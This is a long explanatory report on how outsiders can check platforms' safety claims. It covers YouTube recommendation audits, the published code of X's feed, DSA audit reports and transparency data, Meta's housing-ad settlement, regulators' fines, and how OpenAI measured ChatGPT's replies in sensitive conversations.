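Faddoul and his co-authors measured how often YouTube suggested conspiracy videos, whereas YouTube measured how long people watched borderline ones. The two are related as follows:

watch time from recommendations = number of recommendations × average minutes watched per recommendation

Suppose recommendations fall by 40% and each remaining one leads to half as much viewing. Watch time then falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of its old level, a drop of 70%. This could easily happen if YouTube moved the videos further down the list, where fewer people click, or if it demoted the most popular ones first.

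A difference in definitions could have the same effect. For example, the researchers' classifier might label 100 recommendations conspiratorial, while YouTube considers only 57 of them borderline. If YouTube cuts those 57 by 70%, about 17 remain. With the 43 it left alone, the total is 60, so the researchers find a fall of 40%. The disagreement would then be about whether QAnon and alien videos should count, which a percentage can't settle.

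The two figures also end at different times, YouTube's in October 2019 and the researchers' 40% in February 2020. The weighted share of conspiracy recommendations had been climbing since May 2019, so the researchers would have found a fall of more than 40% in October.

None of this proves that the 70% is correct. It does mean that the 40% can't be used to call it false.

Even if the 70% figure is correct, readers can learn little from it about how much borderline content people watched in total. Chen and her co-authors found that 61% of views of alternative channels in 2020 came from people subscribed to the channel they were watching, and YouTube's measure appears to leave those views out. It also leaves out views that come from search or from links on other sites. If recommendations of channels that viewers didn't subscribe to had supplied a fifth of borderline watch time, cutting that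 portion by 70% would have reduced the total by 14%, or by less if some viewers found the videos another way.

### Which part of the claim each study tests

| Study | Part of the claim it bears on | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Faddoul and colleagues | Whether YouTube recommended fewer such videos after January 2019 | How long anyone watched, or what logged-in users got |
| Buntain and colleagues | Whether the change reduced sharing on other sites | Views on YouTube |
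| Tomlein and colleagues | Whether recommendations to conspiracy viewers improved after mid-2019 | The effect of the first changes |
| Chen and colleagues | How often non-subscribers still followed such recommendations in 2020 | Whether this had fallen |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Whether recommendations led to more extreme viewing than people's own choices in 2023 | Anything about the system before 2019 |

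No study reproduces YouTube's measure, because that would require the company's list of borderline videos and each video's watch time, broken down by how viewers reached it and whether they subscribed to the channel. YouTube has these records, or had them in 2019. An auditor with access to them could have checked the 70% figure by applying the same definition of "borderline" to January and October, without publishing anyone's viewing history.

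Only the first two studies include data from before the announcement. Faddoul and his co-authors could measure a fall because they happened to be recording already. Researchers who started later could not collect a baseline retroactively.

The results from early 2023 are the most recent of the five, and YouTube's recommendations may have changed since. Newer audits cover some of what the older ones left out. For *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026), Chouaki, Nazir and Siby designed test accounts that read news articles on other websites before visiting YouTube, because Google's trackers on those sites may also influence YouTube's recommendations. For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), researchers ran test accounts in Kyrgyzstan and recorded the homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar, which covered much more of YouTube than the logged-out study did. If researchers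 repeated such audits at regular intervals, outsiders would have a baseline from before YouTube's next announcement.

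## What the published code of X's feed reveals

Researchers who study YouTube have to infer how its recommender system works from what it recommends. X has published much of the code behind its feed, starting on 31 March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that "any interested person" could determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

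Code should be better evidence than an announcement because it contains the actual instructions, but few researchers have had any to study. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms, only one of which, about news apps, examined source code. In November 2026 they published a systematic audit of X's code after a large update in September 2025.

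### How the audit worked

The release has about 615,000 lines of code spread over dozens of services, too many to realistically read from top to bottom. Bekavac and Mayer first used X's public statements to list the parts that X described as live or recently changed, such as the use of Grok, its AI language model. They then started from the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produces it. They also checked that the feed really calls each piece of code, since a release can include code that nothing uses. They stopped when they reached the origin of a piece of information, or when the next step was outside the published code, which they recorded as a dead end.

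They graded each part by how far an outsider can inspect it:

| Grade | What outsiders can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The feed drops posts older than 48 hours |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | The weights for likes, replies and so on |
| Interface only | A request to another system, and the kind of answer it returns | Grok's labels for each post |
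| Opaque | Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances to appear |

### One post's path through the feed

To show how this works, Bekavac and Mayer followed one reply through X's system. The person who wrote it pays for a blue checkmark, and the system is determining whether to show it to someone who doesn't follow the writer.

1. **Gathering.** The system collects about 1,700 candidate posts. This reply arrives through a program that merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Unpublished settings determine which sources run.
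2. **Early filters.** The system drops posts that are too old, duplicated or already seen. Outsiders can read these rules in full.
3. **Adding information.** Other X systems supply the author's paid status, a score for how well the post fits the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. The code for these systems is missing.
4. **Ranking.** An unpublished model predicts the chances of 15 kinds of engagement, and the system combines them into a weighted score. It then multiplies this score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56% of the original score. X can change both factors without changing the published code.
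5. **Late filters.** If X has switched them on, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.
6. **Assembly.** The system combines the ranked posts with advertisements and other modules. One of these, a row of videos, comes from a product whose code is missing.

Outsiders can therefore confirm that a three-day-old reply won't get through this route, but they can't tell even roughly how high a new one will rank.

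### Thirteen dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the feed's code depends on something X left out. Among the most important omissions are the real values of the ranking weights. The published code has 30 weights, and all of them default to zero. These defaults would give every post a weighted sum of zero, so X must supply the real weights from elsewhere.

The same audited code can rank two posts in either order, depending on the missing weights. In the invented example near the start, the calm post has a 12% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, while the inflammatory post has a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. The inflammatory post ranks higher if a reply counts for more than about 8 times as much as a like, and otherwise the calm one does.

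The code also has room for 13 pieces of information from Grok about each post, including whether it is spam, "low quality" or "slop", but X does not define these terms or publish the instructions it gives Grok. An auditor can see that a spam filter exists but can't find out how many legitimate posts it removes. Publishing the instructions would help, but auditors would also need the labels X stored, because a language model may label the same post differently the next time.

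Bekavac and Mayer accept that X has to hide some rules from spammers and some trade secrets from competitors, but point out that outsiders can't judge whether a particular omission is justified.

### A political label and a paid boost

The audit also produced evidence in X's favour. One of Grok's labels marks a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral, among other values. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics and it "does not affect the recommendations". Bekavac and Mayer traced the label and found that no filter, ranking factor or model input in the release uses it.

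They also found code that counts how many left, right and neutral posts each viewer gets and logs the counts with the viewer's user ID. The logging is off by default, but X could have switched it on, and systems outside the release could use the results for advertising or to train other models. The release supports X's statement about ranking but can't rule out those other uses.

The code also revealed an important benefit for paid accounts that Twitter had not told its customers about. Twitter's checkmark once meant that the company had verified an account as authentic and notable, but now anyone can buy one with a subscription. The March 2023 code multiplied a paying author's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Narayanan noticed at the time that the subscription page advertised priority for replies but did not mention this boost for ordinary tweets.

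He also warned that the numbers don't measure gains in reach. If a post needs a score of about 0.10 to make it into a feed, quadrupling its score from 0.02 to 0.08 still leaves it out, while quadrupling it from 0.03 to 0.12 gets it in. Only the company could know the average effect, and only if it had run an experiment.

By the 2025 release, these boosts had been removed or no longer ran. But paid status is still an input to the ranking model, which may use it to raise a post's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. X could test this by scoring the same posts with paid status switched on and then off. The European Commission's fine on X in December 2025 covered the checkmark's misleading design but not its effect on ranking.

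### How leftover code misleads

X's published code still contains three older versions of the process that assembles the feed, although the feed X rebuilt in 2025 never calls them. These versions refer to 36 settings that the current code no longer defines, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and a rule that let paying authors reach strangers more easily.

Someone who searched the code for "competitor" could claim that X was hiding its rivals' posts and quote real lines of code as proof. Bekavac and Mayer write that they would have reported such findings themselves if they had not checked which code the feed reaches. Even that check is limited, because the feed described in the release may differ from the one X runs.

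Readers can also wrongly assume that anything missing from the published code no longer exists. The newsletter post *X just open sourced its algorithm* took one of X's 2026 releases for the feed's code "as it runs today". It described a single AI model with "a handful of pipes around it", unlike the older system with parts such as SimClusters, which groups users by interest. But X's August 2026 release includes SimClusters as one of the ways the feed finds posts. X had either left it out of the earlier release or brought it back since.

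### What X released in 2026

X may have replaced the audited code soon after publishing it. In January 2026, X opened a new repository with rewritten code, and Social Media Today reported Musk's statement that AI alone had driven the feed since November. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the new code because they had already begun their study and X's help pages still referred to the old repository. PPC Land reported that Musk had promised to publish all the code that selects posts and advertisements, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed.

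Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, called the January code "less transparent than one might initially assume". Its ranking depends on a large neural network. Code for such a network describes its structure, but which posts it ranks highly depends on numbers set during training. According to the engineer Bessi, a May update added the code that places advertisements and a small trained model that lets outsiders run the ranking process on their own computers.

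The release of 13 August 2026 filled the most obvious gap in the older code by including working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Sharing a copied link | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
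| Reporting the post | −234 |

On the weights for likes and replies alone, the inflammatory post from the earlier example scores 0.075 and ranks above the calm one, which scores 0.065. But if the model also predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that the inflammatory post will be reported, its score falls by 0.023 to 0.052, and it ranks below the calm one. Whether X's formula ranks inflammatory posts higher therefore depends heavily on how well the model predicts rare reports.

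Some readers concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes. X explained the next day that the weights apply to the chance that a particular viewer will do something, not to the number of people who have done it, and that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. For an average post, the risk of a report therefore takes away less than half of what the chance of a like adds.

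The August code also shows how X can limit a post's reach without removing it. Antipov found that posts with certain labels, including some for spam and adult content, can stay visible to the author's followers while X stops recommending them to anyone else. Many users would call this shadowbanning. According to Social Media Today, X is also testing a tool that lets a random group of users download the labels X applied to their accounts and posts over the past month. If the download is complete, those users could check whether X had labeled a post that reached few people.

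*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists what X still withheld in August: the instructions for the AI that classifies posts, the trained numbers of the live ranking model, some rule files, and several thresholds that X had replaced with the placeholder 9.99. If the list is right, outsiders can now see what X rewards, but they still can't predict what a given user will see, as Musk promised in 2023 they would be able to.

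### Is this the code X runs?

Even a complete release would not show whether X uses the code it publishes. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* describes the 2023 release as "highly redacted" but found no sign that the published parts were fake. Published code can also be out of date. Musk said in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, which would mean more than 400 updates by September 2025, but the public repository had two substantive updates in that period.

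Musk has acknowledged the problem. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that he promised in July to publish all of X's code after a security review, and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that it is the code in use. The reviewers could build the program from the published code and compare it with the program on X's servers. X would have to allow such checks repeatedly and without warning, because it could change the program a week after an inspection. The statement about the August release that Social Media Today quotes does not mention outside reviewers.

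### What a cryptographic proof could add

Cryptography offers a way to check without letting anyone into X's data centres. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes three steps, which would work like this for a feed:

1. **Setup.** X translates its ranking model into a long list of simple arithmetic operations. From this list, a program generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. X also publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties it to one set of trained numbers without disclosing them.
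2. **Proof.** When X scores a post, it also produces a short proof that the committed model gave that score for that input.
3. **Check.** Anyone with the checking key can test the proof and get a yes or a no. If X had secretly used a different model, it would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

Daniel Kang and colleagues built a system called ZKML that can do this for Twitter's recommendation model. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that ZKML generates proofs up to 5 times faster than earlier systems, and that its proofs are up to 22 times smaller.

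The main obstacle is still the amount of computation required. According to *zkComposer* (2026), making a proof takes far more computation than running the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and that proofs for the largest AI models take orders of magnitude too much computation for commercial use. A ranking model can be much smaller, but X has to score many posts for every feed. If each proof took one second, proving the scores of 1,700 posts would take about 28 minutes every time someone refreshed the app.

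X could reduce the work by proving only a random sample of its scores. It would first have to commit to all of them, so that it couldn't switch models depending on whether it expected a check. An auditor would then choose which scores X must prove. If X had used a different model for 1% of the scores, 300 random checks would detect this about 95% of the time.

A valid proof would show that X used the committed model, but not that the model is safe, because a model that promotes abuse can pass the test as easily as one that demotes it. The proof wouldn't check the inputs either. If Grok had wrongly labelled a post as spam, the proof would confirm that X calculated the score correctly from the wrong label. The proof would also cover only the steps that X includes, so X could prove every score in a feed while a filter outside the proof removed posts before the model scored them.

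X could extend the proof to its filters, most of which are simple rules, but including Grok would be much harder. *Toward Web 4.0* describes zkLLM as the first system able to prove the output of a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the leading models are widely thought to be many times larger.

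## Audits required by law or settlement

X decides which parts of its code to publish. Companies have less control over a legally required audit, because they have to open their records to an outsider even when they expect a bad result. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires an annual audit of each platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. EY's assessment of Meta's figures was voluntary and covered only one quarter.

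### How a DSA audit works

The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. By law, the fee can't depend on the result, a firm can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and it can't have sold the company other services on the same matters in the year before the audit.

The auditor examines whether the company has met its duties under the DSA. Some duties are narrow, such as offering a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The broadest is to assess the service's "systemic risks" every year, including risks to children, and to take effective measures to reduce those risks. The audit doesn't cover a safety announcement unless it bears on one of these duties.

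The auditor's opinion can be positive (the company complied), positive with comments (it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements) or negative (it did not comply). An auditor who can't reach a conclusion on some point must explain why, and may issue a "disclaimer of opinion". A company that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to report how it will follow the recommendations, or why it won't. Companies must publish their audits within three months of receiving them, but may remove confidential information.

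The rules don't specify how much evidence an auditor needs. They require only that it be relevant, sufficient and reliable.

### One duty, checked in different ways

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. The paper examines how the auditors checked compliance with rules on users' control over their feeds, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive data such as health or religion.

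| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed works for them | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Stated that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving a figure | Accepted the age that users state | Left age detection unexamined because of an open EU investigation |
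| Target no ads by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers can't select such data | Noted that advertisers are contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocks forbidden keywords |

The first row shows how much the choice of method matters. Instagram's option would pass the check EY describes even if it had no effect on the feed. So would a dummy button like the one New York accuses TikTok of giving users who wanted to reset their recommendations. EY used a more demanding check for YouTube, so different standards between audit firms can't explain the difference.

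The checks on sensitive data can also miss indirect targeting. A keyword filter can block an advertiser who asks for "diabetes", but not one who reaches the same people through their interest in sugar-free recipes and glucose meters.

KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence, while the other platforms received positive conclusions on similar questions. A reader who compared only the conclusions would think TikTok was worse, but the difference may be in how frank the auditors were.

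Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. They also have their own method to promote, which is to run test accounts for weeks alongside the conventional audit and would have caught an option that does nothing. But one of their proposed rules is unsound. They would conclude that a platform profiles minors if minors' accounts don't get significantly fewer personalised ads than adults' accounts. A small test often fails to find a significant difference, and a platform that profiled nobody would also break the rule. It is better to compare minors with different interests, as Solarova's test of TikTok's ads did.

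### What happens when someone else pays the auditor

An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client. Solarova and colleagues call this risk "audit capture", but their comparison can't show whether it affected any of the four reports. The best evidence on the subject comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator. They randomly left some factories under the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor. For the others, they changed the auditors' incentives:

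1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians returned to some of the factories, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, even when the true level was above it. Under the new system, they reported higher readings and were much less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit. The factories then reduced their actual pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report. Anyone who compared only the auditors' figures would have thought the reform had made pollution worse.

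The EU could copy much of this. The Commission could assign auditors from a list of qualified firms, pay them from a levy on the platforms, and have a second firm repeat part of each audit. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how well any one change would work alone.

A bigger difficulty is that pollution is much easier to re-check. A second technician can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a numerical limit, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether users have meaningful control over their feeds. Re-checks would work best for figures such as prevalence, because a second group of reviewers could label the same sample of posts. There are also few very large platforms and few firms able to audit them, so even an auditor assigned at random may hope to sell the company other services later.

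### Two sets of books

The DSA also lets outsiders compare a company's records with each other. Whenever a platform removes or restricts something, it must send a statement of reasons to a public database "without undue delay". It also publishes totals in regular transparency reports, and these should match the database.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days and found widespread inconsistencies, most of all in X's entries. The Commission has since required platforms to use a common reporting template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested whether this helped by comparing 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the companies' reports for the same months. The table shows how often platforms acted on their own initiative against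 content that broke their rules.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

Facebook's reported figures roughly match the database, but fewer than 1 in 100 of the actions YouTube reported appear there under the same heading. Misfiling can't explain the gap, because YouTube's entries under all other headings, excluding ads, total only about 2.7 million.

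The errors don't all run in the same direction. Snapchat's database entries include almost 1.8 million actions prompted by notices of illegal content, while its report lists 2,961. This looks more like careless or incompatible record-keeping than deliberate concealment. X's entries are the hardest to excuse. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was 31 days. It also labelled nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it often acted almost instantly.

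The reports contain some odd figures. YouTube claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Companies also had to report how well their automated moderation works, and Facebook reported 100% accuracy, 96% precision and 52% recall, which is the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches.

These three figures can all be correct, but accuracy is nearly useless as a measure of safety for rare content. Suppose that 100 posts in a million break the rules. The system flags 54 posts, 52 of them correctly, and misses the other 48 that break the rules. That makes 50 errors in a million posts, so its accuracy is 99.995%, even though it missed almost half of the rule-breaking posts.

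YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads. In 2021, YouTube said its automated flagging detected "94% of all violative content", so the 0.15% figure almost certainly measures something different. A common template is of little use if companies fill it in by different methods.

A mismatch proves that at least one record is wrong or incomplete, but not which one. The database also doesn't allow anyone to judge whether a decision was right, because the entries don't identify the post. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) argues that the reporting tools let platforms meet the formal requirements with minimal or vague details.

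### How to pass an audit without reducing harm

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by setting one clearly defined measure of harm. But a company that knows the measure can improve its score without making its feed less harmful. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses one way a company could do so.

A platform often has several versions of the same content, such as one video with different captions or thumbnails, or several posts that express the same idea. An auditor's classifier may give "I hate women" a high score for hatefulness but give a less common wording a low score. The platform can then show the low-scoring version, and users see the same hatred as before.

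In a small example from the paper, the auditor scores each recommendation from 0 to 1 and requires an average of at most 0.20. Harmless posts score 0.10. A harmful post scores 0.90 in its original wording and 0.10 when reworded.

- If the platform shows the original, it can make at most 12.5% of its recommendations harmful, since 0.875 × 0.10 + 0.125 × 0.90 = 0.20.
- If it shows the reworded version, it can make all of them harmful and still score only 0.10.

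Burnat and Davidson propose that the auditor first publish groups of versions that mean the same thing, and then give every version the highest score in its group. The reworded post now scores 0.90 as well, so the limit is 12.5% whichever version the platform shows. (The paper gives 10% because it varies the share in steps of five percentage points.)

The correction also turns the score into a guarantee:

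harmful share of recommendations ≤ average score ÷ lowest group score among harmful groups

Here that is 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 22%. The guarantee is looser than the true limit of 12.5% because it leaves out the points that harmless posts account for. The auditor has to add an allowance for any posts that may be in the wrong group.

The guarantee fails if the classifier overlooks a whole type of harm. If no version of a certain post scores above 0.05, the formula gives 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4, or 400%, which rules out nothing. A platform could also find a new wording that the auditor's groups don't include. The auditor should publish the score of each harmful group and leave those with very low scores out of the guarantee.

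The researchers tested the idea only on invented data. In 500 simulated catalogues, a platform that maximised its own benefit could pass the ordinary audit while recommending only harmful content. With the correction, the harmful share averaged 11.6%. These results don't show whether any real platform does this. But Meta's effort to clean up the results of searches that regulators were likely to run in its ad library suggests that companies pay attention to how outsiders measure them.

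### Meta's housing ads

The strongest example of an outside check on a promised change to an algorithm involves housing ads on Facebook. Advertisers choose an audience, but Meta's system selects which people in that audience see the ad. If the system predicts that women will click more often, it may show the ad mostly to women, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. The US Justice Department accused Meta of discrimination in housing ads, and in 2022 Meta agreed to change the system.

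Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the agreement and test the result. Meta's new Variance Reduction System compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For gender, the formula is:

variance = ½ × (difference in men's share + difference in women's share)

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but 40% of the ad's views go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. The system measures this variance repeatedly while the ad runs and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users to reduce it. It does the same for race, using estimates based on surnames and zip codes.

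Unlike most safety promises, the settlement sets numerical targets. These apply to housing ads with at least 1,000 views:

| | Share of ads with a variance of at most 10% | Share of ads with a variance of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 91.7% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race | 81.0% | 61.0% |

An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets the targets. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, but the Justice Department had to approve the choice. Every four months Meta sends Guidehouse figures for each housing ad, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance and compares it with the targets. This can reveal mistakes in Meta's arithmetic but not errors in the view counts, because Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal data and doesn't run its own ads.

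Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf, insurance and university courses. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad so that Meta would apply the new system to it. Each ad had a budget of $20, so the whole set cost at most $1,440.

In the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% for every ad without the system and below 10% for every ad with it. With the system, 15 of the 18 ads were below 5%. There was less to correct for gender, because 15 of 18 ads were already below 5% without the system.

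This is good evidence that Meta changed how it delivers housing ads, but it doesn't prove that the targets were met. The researchers couldn't see the true make-up of the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that used the system. Each ad's audience was bound to look close to that average, because the ads themselves were used to calculate it. The test does firmly show that the system delivered very different ads to similar audiences.

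It also found side effects that the reviewer had no data to detect. With the system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, the gap between the two groups narrowed, but both saw the ad less. When the researchers instead divided the advertiser's budget between groups, the ads reached more people in every group at a lower cost. Meta could therefore probably have met its obligations without making the ads more expensive.

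Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it has no binding targets, and the effect there was much weaker. Black users received 60–65% of the views of the hair-product ad without the system, 55–60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when they labelled it as a housing ad. This comparison covers a single ad shown to three audiences, but it suggests that the numerical targets made a difference.

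Meta could game even the binding targets. They are based on views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would have no variance. They also give every ad equal weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could ignore its largest ads and still meet the 81% target for race. Imana and colleagues found no sign that Meta does this, but recommend that the reviewer check.

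### When regulators check for themselves

A regulator can also demand a figure from a company and punish the company if the figure is wrong. In 2023 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, was preparing a report to help parents choose between platforms, and it asked TikTok how many families used its parental controls, Family Pairing. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, TikTok answered on 4 September and admitted on 1 December that a technical problem had made the data inaccurate.

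In 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million over an information sharing breach. Decision Marketing's *TikTok hit by £1.9m fine for data governance failings* reports that Ofcom received accurate but incomplete data only on 28 March 2024, more than seven months after the original deadline. Research Live's *Ofcom fines TikTok £1.875m over information sharing breach* reports that Ofcom had to remove the details about TikTok's parental controls from its report at a late stage.

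Ofcom said TikTok had not checked its data enough and had been slow to report the error. Ofcom learned of the error because TikTok reported it, and had no count of its own to check against. If TikTok had kept quiet, parents would probably have read the wrong number. The fine gives companies a reason to check their data before they answer a regulator, but a regulator that punishes companies for errors they admit also needs a way to find unreported ones.

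The European Commission tested X's statements more directly. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports that the Commission found X's paid checkmark deceptive and its advertising database unreliable and insufficiently transparent. The Commission also found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. The last two breaches affect outsiders' ability to check every other claim X makes.

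In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for improving transparency and data access (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X is still fighting the fine in the EU's General Court. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

The Commission went further with Temu, an online marketplace, by testing products that Temu's own risk assessment was supposed to cover. Temu had based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products on Temu without revealing why. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or parts that could choke a child, according to the European Commission's *Commission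 fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal goods, and fined it €200 million in May 2026.

Like running a test account, buying products from a marketplace lets testers check it without relying on the company's records. But the Commission's announcement doesn't give Temu's estimate or the failure rates, or explain how the testers selected the products, so outsiders can't work out from it how far wrong Temu was.

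Several cases against social media companies are still open. The European Commission made preliminary findings that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an overview by Sarah K (2026) for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Commission called Meta's assessment of that risk "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence about how many young children use its apps. In November the Commission also announced a preliminary finding against TikTok (European Commission, 2026).

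On 3 December 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam ads, which it says have been shown billions of times in the EU. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments, and Meta failed to learn from experience. Meta can now see the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue.

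The same day, in a separate matter, Meta made legally binding commitments to simplify its tools for reporting content and give users more ways to challenge its moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). Researchers can test the reporting tools with ordinary accounts, without waiting for the next yearly audit.

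## Claims that AI models have become safer

Anyone can test a chatbot such as ChatGPT by typing a question, which makes it easier to examine than a personalised feed. Researchers can send the same thousand prompts to an old model and a new one and compare the replies. But only the developer sees what real users ask and can estimate how often a failure happens in practice. The developer also writes most of the safety tests, grades the answers and chooses which results to publish in the system card, a report on the model's tests and risks issued at release.

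Researchers also have to decide which product to test. The public uses an app, whereas researchers usually connect through an API, which lets a program send prompts automatically. Companies can add filters and hidden instructions to the app, so the same model may behave differently there than through the API.

### OpenAI's figures on mental health

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had reduced unwanted replies by 65–80% in conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide or self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. The announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), gave several kinds of evidence.

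| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who show possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in unwanted replies, real conversations | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in unwanted replies, hard cases, clinicians' grades | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Fall in unwanted replies, hard cases, automated grades | 89% | 61% | 94% |

The last row is calculated from OpenAI's test scores. On psychosis and mania, for example, acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, so unacceptable ones fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other comparisons are with the 15 August version of GPT-5. For psychosis and mania, OpenAI could therefore have announced an improvement of 39%, 65% or 89%.

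OpenAI counts a reply as unwanted if it does "not fully comply with desired behavior" under its internal guides, which covers small lapses as well as dangerous advice. If 90 of every 100 unwanted replies are small lapses and 10 are dangerous, OpenAI could cut unwanted replies by 65% without preventing any of the dangerous ones. OpenAI gave no baseline for the cuts in real conversations, and Georgetown Law (2025) criticised it for not describing in detail how it identified problematic exchanges.

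ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages amount to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These are rough estimates, because rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 100 of every million messages really indicate psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest will flag about 1,090 messages, and more than nine in ten of those will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem. The conversations the detector misses may matter more, because a chatbot is probably most likely to reply badly when the signs of distress are subtle.

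### Tests built from a model's old mistakes

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Such tests can show whether a developer has fixed known faults, but they exaggerate overall progress.

Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, but mostly on different ones. The first model scores 0% on a test made up only of prompts it failed. If the second model fails on a tenth of those prompts, it scores 90% and looks far safer, although both models fail equally often overall. A test made up of the second model's failures would give the opposite result.

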